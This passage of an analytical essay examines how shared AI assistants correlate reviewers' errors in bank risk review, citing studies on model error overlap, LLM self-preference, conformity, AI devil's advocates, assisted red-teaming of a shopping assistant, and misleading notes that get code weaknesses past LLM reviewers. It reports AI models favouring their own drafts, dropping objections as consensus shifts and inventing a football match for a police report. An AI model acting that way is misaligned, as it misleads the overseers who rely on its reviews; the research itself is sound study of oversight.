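| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

Each reviewer misses 20% of problems in every row, so a bank that tested its reviewers one at a time would see no difference between these cases.

Counting how often the reviewers agree would not reveal r either. Chang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Agent Screening*, prove that agreement among any number of AI agents shows only that they concur. In their example, three AI reviewers select 200 of 1,000 papers and human experts accept 120 of those. No expert has looked at the other 800, so the AI reviewers may have found every acceptable paper or only 13% of them. If experts judged a random 192 of those 800, they could estimate how many acceptable papers the AI missed to within about 50. Similarly, a bank would have to reopen some supplier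 files that both lines had passed.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

Internal audit might make different errors from the compliance officer if it used another company's model, but models from different companies still have many errors in common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' errors become more similar as the models become more capable.

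Newer models show a similar pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two answers and checked their choices against trusted labels. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. If two models each have an error rate of 8%, a correlation of 0.56 means both would be wrong on about 4.8% of cases, compared with 0.6% if their errors were independent.

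Strong models shared far fewer errors with small models that anyone can download, with a correlation of only 0.07. But the small models were right only 66% of the time, and a weak second reviewer can be independent mainly because it makes so many mistakes. A majority vote of six strong models and five small ones was right in 91.5% of cases, slightly below the 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

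Using the same model doesn't necessarily make r equal to 1. Hossain and colleagues gave each small model two different prompts and compared the errors. On one dataset, the errors from the two prompts were less alike than those of different models, and on another they were more alike. An auditor who asks the compliance officer's model a new question may therefore get partly different mistakes, but one who reads the officer's saved summary gets the same mistakes the officer did.

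Legal questions are closer to compliance work. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a vote among them was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. These numbers probably overstate how often models would make the same false statement about a supplier, because a test offers only a few wrong answers and one may be especially tempting. But omissions are more worrying in a supplier review, and models that all overlook the certificate's scope have made the same mistake.

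Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, measured how often AI models make the same mistakes, using real and AI-generated photographs like those people submit with insurance claims and consumer complaints. Between pairs of models, correctness on the same image correlated at 0.66 to 0.84. All four models missed the same 38.8% of the fakes, compared with an expected 9.9% if their errors were independent. Part of this gap arises because some fakes were harder for every model to detect, but whatever the reason, a fraudulent claim gets through if every model misses it.

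People's results correlated with the models' at only 0.26 to 0.34. One fake photograph showed burnt toast and freshly diced tomatoes on the same plate. A participant judged it fake because nobody would serve them together, while all four models confidently classified it as real. The 136 participants were not experts, though, and they wrongly rejected about a third of the real photographs, while the models rejected none.

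People's judgments may become less independent of AI models once they use them. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions related to AI safety, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. Without assistance, groups of three people had an error correlation of 0.41 with a model, compared with 0.60 between Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini. Other groups saw Sonnet's three best answers with reasons. On questions Sonnet got wrong, accuracy was 36.7% without this help and 20.6% with it. Overall accuracy was similar, at 62.5% without help and 61.7% with it.

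These percentages imply that the correlation between people's errors and Sonnet's rose from about 0.39 to 0.62, which is roughly the correlation between two models' errors. If Sonnet's errors were the only link between two reviewers, the correlation between the reviewers' errors would be the square of those numbers, so it would rise from 0.15 to 0.38. With p = 0.2, the chance that both miss would rise from about 6% to 10%.

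This study is only a rough guide to what might happen in a bank. The participants were online workers, Shi and colleagues did not design the comparison to establish cause, and they deliberately chose questions that models found hard. A compliance officer's assistant should make fewer mistakes, but the officer may also have less time to notice them.

### When a model checks its own draft

An auditor might ask a model to check an assessment it wrote. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers with the authorship hidden. The researchers compared each model's ranking of its own answer with the average ranking from the other seven, so that a model with excellent answers would not look biased just for ranking them highly.

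On average, models ranked their own answers 1.22 positions higher than the other models did. The bias ranged from 0.32 positions for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The average bias was similar, at 1.27 positions, when models judged answers from their own company's two models. But that average includes each model's own answers, so it doesn't show whether another model from the same company would judge more fairly. Doctors had not finished checking the answers, so the other seven models' rankings were not necessarily more accurate.

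*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) cites earlier research in which models that were better at recognising their own text favoured it more. In the medical experiment, however, telling the models who wrote each answer slightly reduced the bias. That result is consistent with the models preferring a familiar style, and removing the author's name from a draft would not prevent that preference.

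Risk reviewers usually judge whether one draft is good enough, which is closer to scoring it than to ranking eight drafts, and the scoring results were mixed. On a scale from 0 to 5, four of the eight models scored their own answers 0.32 to 0.67 points higher than the other models did, but GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower. *UDA* (2025) likewise found that some models overrate their own answers and others underrate them. A bank therefore can't assume that its model will be lenient toward its own drafts.

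Even a model with no preference for its own writing can approve its own mistakes. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark other models' work, wrong answers passed whenever the marking model had made the same error. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the marker, especially those from the same company. A model that treats a head-office certificate as sufficient could list it as a strength in the draft and then accept it again during the review.

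### Do assisted writers raise the same concerns?

Two officers' reviews may also become more alike because an assistant suggests the same points to both. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes an experiment by Padmakumar and He in which people wrote argumentative essays alone, with a basic LLM, or with one trained on human feedback. Essays written with the feedback-trained model were more similar to one another in wording and content. In another experiment it describes, people who used ChatGPT each came up with more ideas, but different people's ideas overlapped more.

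Other evidence suggests that the convergence is mostly in style. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a computing conference, cites an analysis of 880,000 texts in which LLMs made the writing more uniform but left the core content the same. Uniform style is harmless in risk memos and may make them easier to compare, which is why banks use templates.

Convergence in content could do more damage. Suppose that, without an assistant, one officer would have raised the subcontractor, another the supplier's debts and a third the difficulty of ending the contract. With an assistant, all three write excellent paragraphs about data security instead. The team then notices fewer problems, even though each memo may be better than before.

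But variety is worth more in essays and stories than in risk reviews. If the certificate is the real problem, every officer should find it. These writing experiments did not measure how many real problems nobody raises, which is what matters in a risk review.

Scientific peer review is a closer comparison because its purpose is to find faults. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that LLM-generated reviews are already changing the criteria reviewers apply to papers. It also cites research in which AI-assisted writing became more alike even when people used models from different companies. If compliance memos changed in the same way, adding an assistant from another company might not restore the range of concerns that reviewers raise.

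### One answer copied into ten claims

Software can also make errors perfectly correlated by copying an answer from one question to others. Companies subject to several sets of rules often have to answer overlapping questions, so compliance platforms link those questions to save work. *The Amplifier Effect* (Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues, 2026) examines two EU-funded platforms for small and medium-sized companies, CYBERFORT and CYBER-BRIDGE. When a user answers one question, the platform copies the answer and its supporting evidence to every linked question, including those linked only through another question. People create some of the links. An AI service suggests others, and each suggestion a user accepts means later answers are copied to more questions.

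Kekatos and colleagues estimate the number of compliance claims that rest on one answer as:

1 + k(F−1)

Here F is the number of regulatory frameworks and k is, in effect, the average number of linked questions in each of the other frameworks. With k = 3 and F = 4, one human answer supports 1 + 3 × 3 = 10 claims. The paper describes this as an upper bound, but k is an average, so an answer to a question with unusually many links could support more claims.

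In their example, a user answers "yes" when asked whether the company's risk assessment covers known vulnerabilities, and attaches a security scanner's report. The platform also enters "yes" for three other questions, one of which asks whether the company's products are free of known exploitable vulnerabilities when they go on sale. That is a much stronger claim, since a company can know about a weakness and still sell the product. If the scan covered only one of three product components, all four answers rest on inadequate evidence.

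When one answer is copied across linked questions, the resulting claims are all right or all wrong together, though copying does not necessarily increase the average number of wrong claims. If an answer has a 5% chance of being wrong for every linked question, ten copies contain half an error on average, as do ten separate answers. With separate answers, one "no" among nine "yes" answers would give an auditor a reason to look. An auditor who samples three copied claims finds the same answer and the same report each time, and may take the consistency as confirmation.

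The paper assesses software design and did not measure users, so it doesn't show how often people answer wrongly or fail to notice the copying. The researchers scored 13 tools, inspecting the code of their own two and relying on public information for the other 11. They recommend asking users to confirm a copied answer before it changes an earlier one. Confirming answers would use up some of the time the feature saves, which matters to a company with one person responsible for security.

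### Were human reviewers ever independent?

A defender of shared assistants could reply that two reviewers at the same bank already have the same employer and similar training and templates. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) notes that even people who decide separately tend to use similar information, so their errors correlate before they discuss the case. If so, reviewers who share a model should be compared with reviewers who don't, whose errors already correlate, rather than with perfectly independent ones.

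The formula shows how much this matters. Suppose an assistant halves each reviewer's miss rate from 20% to 10%:

| Two reviewers | Each misses | r | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, fully independent | 20% | 0 | 4.0% |
| No AI, similar training and templates | 20% | 0.3 | 8.8% |
| Same assistant, moderate reliance | 10% | 0.5 | 5.5% |
| Same assistant, heavy reliance | 10% | 0.9 | 9.1% |
| Equally accurate, but mostly separate | 10% | 0.2 | 2.8% |

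The shared assistant with moderate reliance does worse than fully independent reviewers, but better than reviewers whose misses already correlate at 0.3, until r reaches about 0.87. This supports the reply that a shared model can make a two-person review safer. The last row shows how much more the bank could gain if it kept the accuracy and avoided most of the correlation.

Nobody seems to have measured the correlation (r) between compliance officers' errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters and finds an average of 0.77 among three older LLMs. That contrast may be exaggerated because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome. By this measure, two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, even if they had never shared any information.

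A model can also contribute something that another colleague would not. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) combined diagnoses from physicians and five LLMs on 2,133 written medical cases. When an LLM left the correct diagnosis off its list, an individual physician included it 30% to 38% of the time, depending on the LLM. LLMs also often caught diagnoses that physicians missed. Adding one of the two best LLMs to a group of physicians improved the group's accuracy more than adding another physician did.

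However, those physicians made their diagnoses without seeing the LLMs' answers. The result supports using a model as an additional reviewer, which is different from giving its draft to both existing reviewers. If both reviewers see the draft, the bank gains the model's view but may lose some of what they would have noticed on their own.

Models may also be more like human colleagues than they seem, because they learn from human writing. Spiro found that the LLMs' biases across five topics closely resembled those of human forecasters from before ChatGPT existed, though five topics are too few to be confident. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, found a similar overlap in ten existing datasets, including skin cancer diagnoses and deepfake videos. They calculated that having a person and an AI judge each case separately, with a second person settling any disagreement,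 would be 4.45 percentage points more accurate than letting a person decide after seeing the AI's advice. But cases that mislead an AI often mislead people too. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the second person sided with the first only 47% of the time.

AI assistance can even make people's errors less alike. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) reports a cancer diagnosis experiment in which some participants had help from a predictive AI system on their first 15 cases, then worked alone on the next 15. Their score for shared errors on those later cases was 18.4, compared with 31.9 for people who had never had the AI. They seem to have learned from it. That is encouraging for training new compliance officers, although the system was not an LLM and the participants could not see its answers during the later cases.

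A shared model can also spread a blind spot further than shared training and templates do. Colleagues at one bank may miss the same problem, but another bank has different templates and managers, so its officers may still refuse the supplier. That is less likely if both banks use the same model, or models with similar errors. Kim and colleagues simulated a comparable problem in hiring, where 20 employers each used a randomly chosen LLM to select the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if each employer had chosen at random. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so the gap is not all error. In supplier review, the danger is mistaken approval, since a supplier whose paperwork hides its weaknesses from one language model could be approved by many banks at once.

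## What happens to minority opinions when an AI joins the discussion?

Many risk decisions go to a committee, where anyone who objects must do so in front of colleagues. Suppose the bank's risk committee has five members. Four have read the LLM's draft on the supplier and favour approval. The fifth has noticed that the certificate does not cover the subcontractor, and must decide whether to say so. An AI that takes part in the meeting could make speaking up easier by raising doubts of its own. It could also help the other four agree before the fifth has spoken.

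### Why a single dissenter matters

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The task was easy, but everyone else in the room was secretly working for Asch, and on some rounds they all gave the same wrong answer aloud. The 123 real participants answered wrongly on 36.8% of those rounds, according to Franzen and Mader's *The power of social influence* (2023). When Franzen and Mader repeated the experiment in Switzerland, the figure was 33%, and paying people for correct answers lowered it only to 25%. On political questions, which are closer to risk ratings than line judgments are, 38% of answers conformed.

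People may go along with a group because they think the others are probably right, or because they don't want to stand out. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) calls these informational and normative conformity. A committee member who has been convinced by the others no longer has an objection to raise, but one who only wants to avoid friction still does, and might raise it if that became easier.

Dissent is much easier with one ally. In Asch's 1951 experiment, conformity fell from about 32% to 5.5% once one other person disagreed with the majority, according to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026). Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist who has long studied dissent, says in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that "the majority's power lies in their unanimity", and that a challenger frees other people even when wrong. This is probably the best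 argument for an AI objector. If it questions a supplier's prices, even mistakenly, a committee member with doubts no longer has to be the first to disagree.

Asch studied strangers, whereas the psychologist Irving Janis argued in the 1970s that close-knit groups are prone to groupthink because their members value harmony too highly. Janis based the theory on foreign policy failures such as the American-backed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. That evidence is weaker than the theory's fame suggests, because Janis already knew the decisions had gone badly when he looked for groupthink in them. The management researchers Ramon Aldag and Sally Fuller also criticised the theory as too deterministic. Groups can agree quickly and be right, so a rise in agreement after an AI joins a meeting is not enough to show groupthink.

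### Sincere and assigned objections

Organisations that want more disagreement often appoint a devil's advocate. Nemeth tested whether this works as well as real dissent, and describes the research in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the first experiment, groups of four discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should receive. Each participant favoured a low award and saw scripted messages from the other three. In some groups, one of the three sincerely argued for a high award, and in others that person made the same arguments because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

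In one experiment, people who faced a sincere dissenter had more thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who faced a devil's advocate thought of more reasons why they had been right. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) reports a second experiment, which counted the solutions people proposed to a management problem. Sincere dissent led to more and better solutions than any of three kinds of devil's advocate. Everyone knew that one of the three really believed the position, so asking someone to play the role seems to have been enough to remove the benefit. Nemeth suggests that role-playing shows no courage, and that people respond differently to someone they cannot hope to persuade.

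These experiments measured thoughts and ideas, not whether groups made the right decision. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite Schwenk's 1990 research summary, in which people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who were not. The findings are compatible if an assigned objection is better than none but worse than a sincere one. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) supports the idea that sincere objections work better. Among its 201 participants, who were employees and managers from companies and public bodies, real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from looking only for information that supported their favourite option.

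An LLM told to object is also playing a role, and it has no reputation to risk, so by Nemeth's reasoning it should be a poor substitute for the fifth committee member. Researchers have still been trying LLMs in this role since at least 2024, when Chiang, Lu and colleagues added an LLM devil's advocate to groups already making decisions with AI help (*Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*). Two of those researchers later worked on a larger experiment that combined the devil's advocate with other kinds of help.

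### More agreement, right and wrong

Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, asked 138 groups of three strangers to choose the best of three candidates for a university post. Everyone saw four ratings of each candidate, and each member privately saw two more. The best candidate had four "exceptional" ratings and the others had three each, but no member had enough information to tell this alone. Before the discussion, each member's information favoured a different candidate.

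Some three-person groups discussed the candidates without help, while others had an LLM that followed their text chat. The LLM could summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member, or argue for a rival candidate when the group seemed to be agreeing too quickly. It messaged each member privately in some groups and everyone at once in others. It was not told which candidate was best. All three members voted for the best candidate in 32.6% of groups without the LLM and 56.5% of groups with either version. Groups with an LLM also sent nearly 60% more messages expressing agreement.

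The paper does not say how many groups agreed on a wrong candidate, but its other figures reveal the number. The odds of a unanimous vote were 4.11 times as high with the private LLM as without one, and 4.75 times as high with the shared LLM. With 46 groups in each condition, only one set of whole numbers fits those ratios:

| Final vote | No LLM | Private LLM | Shared LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous for the best candidate | 15 | 26 | 26 |
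| Unanimous for a wrong candidate | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| Split | 23 | 9 | 8 |

Unanimous wrong decisions rose from 8 to 11 or 12, but a difference that small could easily be chance. A unanimous vote was about as trustworthy with the LLM (right 70% or 68% of the time) as without it (65%). These numbers give little support to the fear that the LLM caused groupthink.

The larger change is that split votes became much rarer. A split vote is useful to a risk committee because it shows the chair that something is unresolved. The LLM made groups more likely to agree on the best candidate, but the groups that didn't were more often unanimous for a different one (23 of 40 with the LLM, compared with 8 of 31 without it).

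Some of the apparent gain in accuracy may also come from persuading the last holdout to join the majority. Córdova and colleagues counted a group as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate, so a two-to-one vote for that candidate counted as a failure. Each of the three members had seen enough information to identify the best candidate in 12 groups with the private LLM and in 15 groups without an LLM. Groups with the private LLM therefore agreed on the right answer more often even though their members were no better informed. Participants also earned a bonus if everyone chose the best candidate, which gave holdouts a reason to join the others.

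Microsoft researchers had less success with a similar task. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026), 281 groups of five chose a city to host a sporting event. Some groups had an LLM facilitator that drew out quiet members and kept track of pros and cons. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61% of these groups, compared with 39% of groups without a facilitator. But 23% of the groups with an LLM chose the best city, compared with 31% of those without a facilitator, a difference that was not statistically significant. If the groups with an LLM had added up the pros and cons they mentioned, 63% would have chosen the best city.

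In the Microsoft experiment, every member's information favoured the same wrong city, while Córdova's groups began with three favourites. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, found that this kind of difference mattered in 135 groups working without AI. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong preference hardly ever found the best option, while groups that began with different preferences did significantly better, even when nobody's first choice was right. In Córdova's task, some member's information had favoured whichever rival the LLM argued for, so its devil's advocate may have worked partly by reviving a real disagreement.

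That is only one possible explanation, because the experiments also used different LLMs and Microsoft's was not instructed to argue against consensus. If it is right, a committee whose members have all read the same draft is in the worse position, because they start out agreeing that the supplier is "medium" and an AI that gets everyone to speak may not change that.

### A junior member among three seniors

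Dissent is harder when the people who disagree with you also control your pay. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reproduced some of this pressure with 24 groups of four people in South Korea. In each group, three people played seniors and one played a junior, who was told that the seniors' evaluation would affect pay. The groups chose a team leader and a contractor, with instructions that led the seniors to prefer a safe option and the junior to prefer a bolder one.

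Each group made one decision without AI and one with it. In half the groups, an LLM regularly posted its own counterarguments to the majority view. In the other half, the junior could also send objections to the LLM privately, and it would rephrase and post them as its own. The seniors did not know about this feature, so they could not tell which messages came from the junior. The juniors' average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, and the amount they typed were as follows:

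| Measure | No AI | AI counterarguments | Counterarguments and relayed objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe to disagree | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfied with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

The AI's own counterarguments made juniors more satisfied and less marginalised. In interviews, participants described a more open atmosphere, and one junior said the AI's disagreement meant "I wasn't the only one who stood out from the group". This resembles the ally effect in Asch's experiment, but the AI's counterarguments did not lead juniors to write more. Only 12 juniors used each version, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

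Relaying the objections had the opposite result. Juniors typed more but felt significantly less safe. They did not send more messages, and the increase in typing was not statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. One reason they felt less safe is that seniors felt free to dismiss the AI. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one said. A junior who had written the message knew the seniors were ignoring a person, but could not respond without giving away who had written it. Juniors also had to wait for the AI's next turn to speak, and one complained that the AI made their idea sound too formal.

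Some seniors found the AI unconvincing because its position shifted with the group's consensus. Models that change their position when an audit partner disagrees may do the same in a meeting, and a committee has little reason to take an objection seriously if the model soon drops it.

### When several AIs take part

The groups discussed so far included at most one AI, but in an ordinary meeting several members may consult an assistant. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied quiz teams that received advice from AIs. Teams abandoned a correct answer for wrong AI advice 1.7% of the time overall, but more than 10% of the time when the AIs agreed on the same wrong answer. An AI can also entrench a team's mistake by agreeing with it. When one AI confirmed a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt correct advice 64.5% of the time, compared with 3.9% across all cases.

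This suggests that an AI can exert informational pressure, although *More Isn't Always Better* reports mixed findings on whether people treat agreement among AIs as a sign of reliability. Normative pressure from machines is generally weaker. The fifth committee member may not mind disagreeing with a chatbot, but will probably mind if four colleagues can point out that their assistants agree with them. If those assistants run on the same model, their agreement adds little evidence.

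The number of AIs can also affect whose words a group adopts. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, had people and AI agents describe an abstract shape in random pairs over 40 rounds. When one in eight participants was an AI, groups agreed more closely than all-human groups did, and mostly used the humans' descriptions. Agreement weakened when a third or half were AIs. It recovered when three quarters were AIs, but the groups then described the shape as the AIs did, listing triangles and squares where people had described a sitting rabbit.

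At first, people resisted wording they thought came from an AI, but they gradually adopted it as the group did. The AIs had an advantage because they started out with similar descriptions and changed them less. The experiment suggests how a concrete warning about customers' passport scans could become a general remark about third-party controls if most members of a group draft their comments with AI. But no description in the experiment was wrong, so it doesn't show that people would give up a correct objection.

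A person's support also doesn't reliably help an LLM hold a minority position. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, twelve models conformed to a majority 13.3% of the time when they had no ally and 14.1% when they had one, a difference that was not statistically significant. Larger models conformed slightly less with an ally, while some smaller ones conformed more.

### Can a committee feel challenged without hearing its own dissenter?

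Suppose the AI objector asks the committee about the supplier's prices, its debts and the length of the contract. The members answer each question, and the minutes record a thorough discussion. Nobody mentions the subcontractor, because the fifth member said nothing and the AI was working from the same draft as everyone else. The committee may now be more confident than if it had not discussed the contract.

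Nemeth's first experiment gives some reason to expect this, since people who faced a devil's advocate came up with more arguments for their own side. In Lee's experiment, the AI's counterarguments raised juniors' satisfaction by more than a point, yet across the experiment about 80% of final decisions matched the seniors' preference. The tasks had no correct answer, so the seniors' preferences were not necessarily wrong. But a committee that judged its AI objector by how members felt afterwards could conclude that dissent was thriving even if its decisions had hardly changed.

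The AI's questions could instead prompt the fifth member to speak, and even a poor question might do that if Nemeth is right about challengers. Lee and colleagues suggest that a group should have to respond to each counterargument before it votes, for instance with a short reply from every member. This would give the fifth member a turn to speak, but the AI's objections could also take up the meeting. An experiment could compare these possibilities by giving one member a decisive fact and recording how often that person raises it with and without an AI objector. Córdova and colleagues came closest to this experiment. Their groups mentioned an average of 2.3 privately held ratings of the best candidate with the shared LLM and 1.7 without it.

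### From strangers to a risk committee

Córdova's participants met once, exchanged about 27 short messages and never had to work together again. Members of a risk committee meet regularly and remember who delayed whose project. Objecting is riskier for them, so an AI that makes disagreement feel normal might help them more than it helps strangers. But they may listen to the AI's objections at first and ignore them by the tenth meeting, having learned that it always finds something to object to.

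The experiments also give dissenters less authority than they can have at work. Lee's junior had no formal power, whereas a compliance officer may be able to refuse approval and has a professional duty to speak up. Lee's junior was also arguing for more risk against three cautious seniors. A compliance officer usually argues for less risk, and colleagues might find a warning about customer data harder to dismiss than a call to be bold, whoever delivers it.

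Risk committees also seldom have a task in which everyone wants the same answer and a few facts settle it. The head of payments may understand the subcontractor problem and still want the contract signed. Pooling information, which Córdova's LLM helped with, would not resolve that disagreement. The useful outcome may then be a split vote with the reasons on record, which Córdova and colleagues would have counted as a failure.

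## What has happened where AI entered security and safety review?

Security and safety reviewers look for ways a product or plan could do harm, usually before it goes ahead. AI has helped them find more faults, but there is less evidence that it helps them judge which faults are real. In some organisations, AI has also changed who reviews a decision, or whether anyone does.

### More faults found, few reports edited

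Companies often have people try to make an AI product misbehave so they can find problems before customers do. This is called red-teaming. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) had 71 students look for failures in a shopping assistant, such as unsafe advice or invented product details. Most had never red-teamed before. Each student worked for 12 minutes alone and 12 minutes with three AI helpers, and about half started with the helpers. One helper suggested messages to send, one flagged possible failures in the replies, and one drafted the report.

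| Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that testers counted as successful | 11 of 248 | 51 of 310 |
| Kinds of approach each tester tried, on average | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Attempts that testers rated high or critical in severity | 14% | 43% |
| Median length of a report | 16 words | 52 words |

The average tester's success rate rose from 4.0% to 14.2% with the AI helpers. Thirty testers did better with the helpers, six did worse, and the other 35 found nothing either way. The class covered every kind of approach with or without AI, so the helpers widened each person's search more than the group's. That would still be useful to a company with only two or three testers.

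Some of the rise may come from more generous marking. The testers decided whether their own attempts had succeeded, usually after an AI helper had flagged a failure. Even messages that testers wrote themselves succeeded 12.9% of the time in the assisted session, compared with 4.4% in the unassisted one. The testers may have learned from the suggestions, as several said, or they may have counted more replies as failures because the AI had flagged them. To separate these explanations, experts would have to judge the replies without knowing which session they came from.

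The AI flagged a failure in 275 of the 310 assisted attempts, and some testers complained that it flagged harmless replies. Testers recorded the same type of failure as the AI in 264 of those 275 cases, but they counted only 51 attempts as successes, so they apparently didn't accept most of the flags. They may simply have left the AI's labels unchanged, and someone reading the records later could mistake those labels for the testers' own findings.

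Testers also submitted 150 of the 160 AI-drafted reports unedited. One said that with AI "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it". The figure doesn't show that errors got through, because an accurate draft needs no editing. The testers were also students in a class exercise, so professionals might not do the same.

Park and colleagues distinguish help that gives people material to think about from help that does part of their thinking. The suggested messages were mostly the first kind, although six testers said the suggestions had narrowed their ideas. The verdicts and draft reports were the second kind. In the supplier review, a compliance officer given a list of pages to compare would still have to make a judgement, but one given a finished rating would only have to approve it.

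Four professionals who later examined the system wanted to test the AI helpers as well as the shopping assistant. Some warned that a model can repeat the blind spots of the model it audits. That could have happened here, because the helpers and the shopping assistant all ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 models.

### Models that accept a clean result

Security teams also use static analysers, which look for weaknesses in code without running it. These tools raise so many false alarms that developers often ignore them. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) describes industrial systems in which an LLM removed most of the false alarms and kept most of the real ones. It also cites other research in which coding agents removed most false alarms but risked discarding real weaknesses.

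Liu and Gao studied what happens when the scanning tool is wrong. They used 916 pairs of code snippets, each pair containing one version with a known weakness and one with it repaired. Eleven model configurations from four companies judged whether the code was safe, given different notes from the tool. Some notes were true. Others falsely stated that a missing safety check was present, or that a check added by the repair was missing.

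False assurances lowered the detection of real weaknesses by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same parts of the code. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy and often raised it because the model looked for the check and found it. In a replication with seven new models, false assurances again had more influence than false alarms.

An alarm may be easier to disprove than an assurance. The model can refute a claim that a check is missing by finding the check, but to refute a claim that the check is present, it has to search the code and find nothing. An LLM could accept the supplier's assurance, its certificate, for the same reason, while carefully questioning a customer complaint. This bias favours whoever wants approval, because suppliers and business teams send reviewers far more assurances than warnings.

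Instructing the model to treat assurances as claims to verify worked well at first but failed on new code. Another method checked each note in a separate step, then showed the model which notes had proved false. This raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points on 300 new pairs. For a second model, the gain was about half as large and not statistically significant.

In a small preliminary trial, a checklist made one model less accurate. The model judged 11 of 30 pairs correctly when it was given the tool's facts, but only five or six when it had to work through those facts as a list. After it had addressed every item, it was more likely to call the code safe.

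These experiments had no human reviewers, and the researchers wrote the false notes themselves, so the 19-point increase in missed weaknesses does not predict how many more a security team would miss. That would depend heavily on how often real scanning tools give false assurances. People who submit code can also try to mislead an LLM reviewer, with mixed results. In research that Liu and Gao cite, misleading descriptions got 32 of 33 real weaknesses past working review systems, while a test with 100 samples found no significant effect of misleading comments on leading models.

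### When no human reviewer sees the product

For years, Meta generally required human reviewers to assess the risks of new features on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp before release. In May 2025, NPR reported on internal documents describing plans to automate up to 90% of these assessments. Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually receives an instant decision listing risks and the requirements for addressing them. The team then confirms that it has met those requirements. People still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but no longer by default.

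Meta answered that it automated only low-risk decisions and still used human expertise for new and complex issues, but NPR reported that the documents showed Meta was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. In October 2025, Meta cut jobs in its risk review organisation as automated checks replaced more of the manual work.

The case shows that Meta was willing to remove human challenge from most of its product reviews, but not that worse products got through, since the company has not published a comparison of harms before and after the change. Automated rules may well be more consistent than a tired reviewer and could leave experts more time for difficult products.

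The questionnaire is the weak point because a product team that does not recognise a risk will not report it, and the system may then classify the product as low-risk. In the supplier review, this would be like letting the payments department decide whether the compliance officer sees the file. The department could answer every question honestly and still leave out the subcontractor.

### A football match that never took place

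In November 2025, Aston Villa played the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham without visiting fans. A local safety advisory group had barred them on the advice of West Midlands Police. The police report to the group mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham United that never took place.

The chief constable, Craig Guildford, first told members of Parliament that the force did not use AI and that the error came from a Google search. In January 2026 he corrected this in a letter to the Home Affairs Committee, saying the error had come from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. He retired within days, after the Home Secretary said she had lost confidence in him.

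In a review for the Home Secretary, Sir Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, found confirmation bias and said the force had looked for evidence to support the ban it wanted instead of following the evidence. The invented match was one of several inaccuracies in the police report. People introduced others, including claims, disputed by Dutch police, about disorder around a Maccabi match in Amsterdam.

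So the AI did not create the bias, and the force would probably have recommended a ban even without the invented match. But the match fitted what officers already believed, so they had little reason to check it, although anyone could have looked up the fixture in a minute. Officers would probably have examined a false statement more closely if it had contradicted the case for a ban.

The police were also the cautious party in this case, advising against letting fans attend much as a compliance officer might advise against a supplier. An oversight function can therefore misuse AI to strengthen an objection as well as to excuse an approval. The safety group was badly placed to challenge the police because it depended on them for its information.

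Guildford's first answer also suggests that a manager may not know about staff's use of AI even after it has entered a public decision.

### More code than people can review

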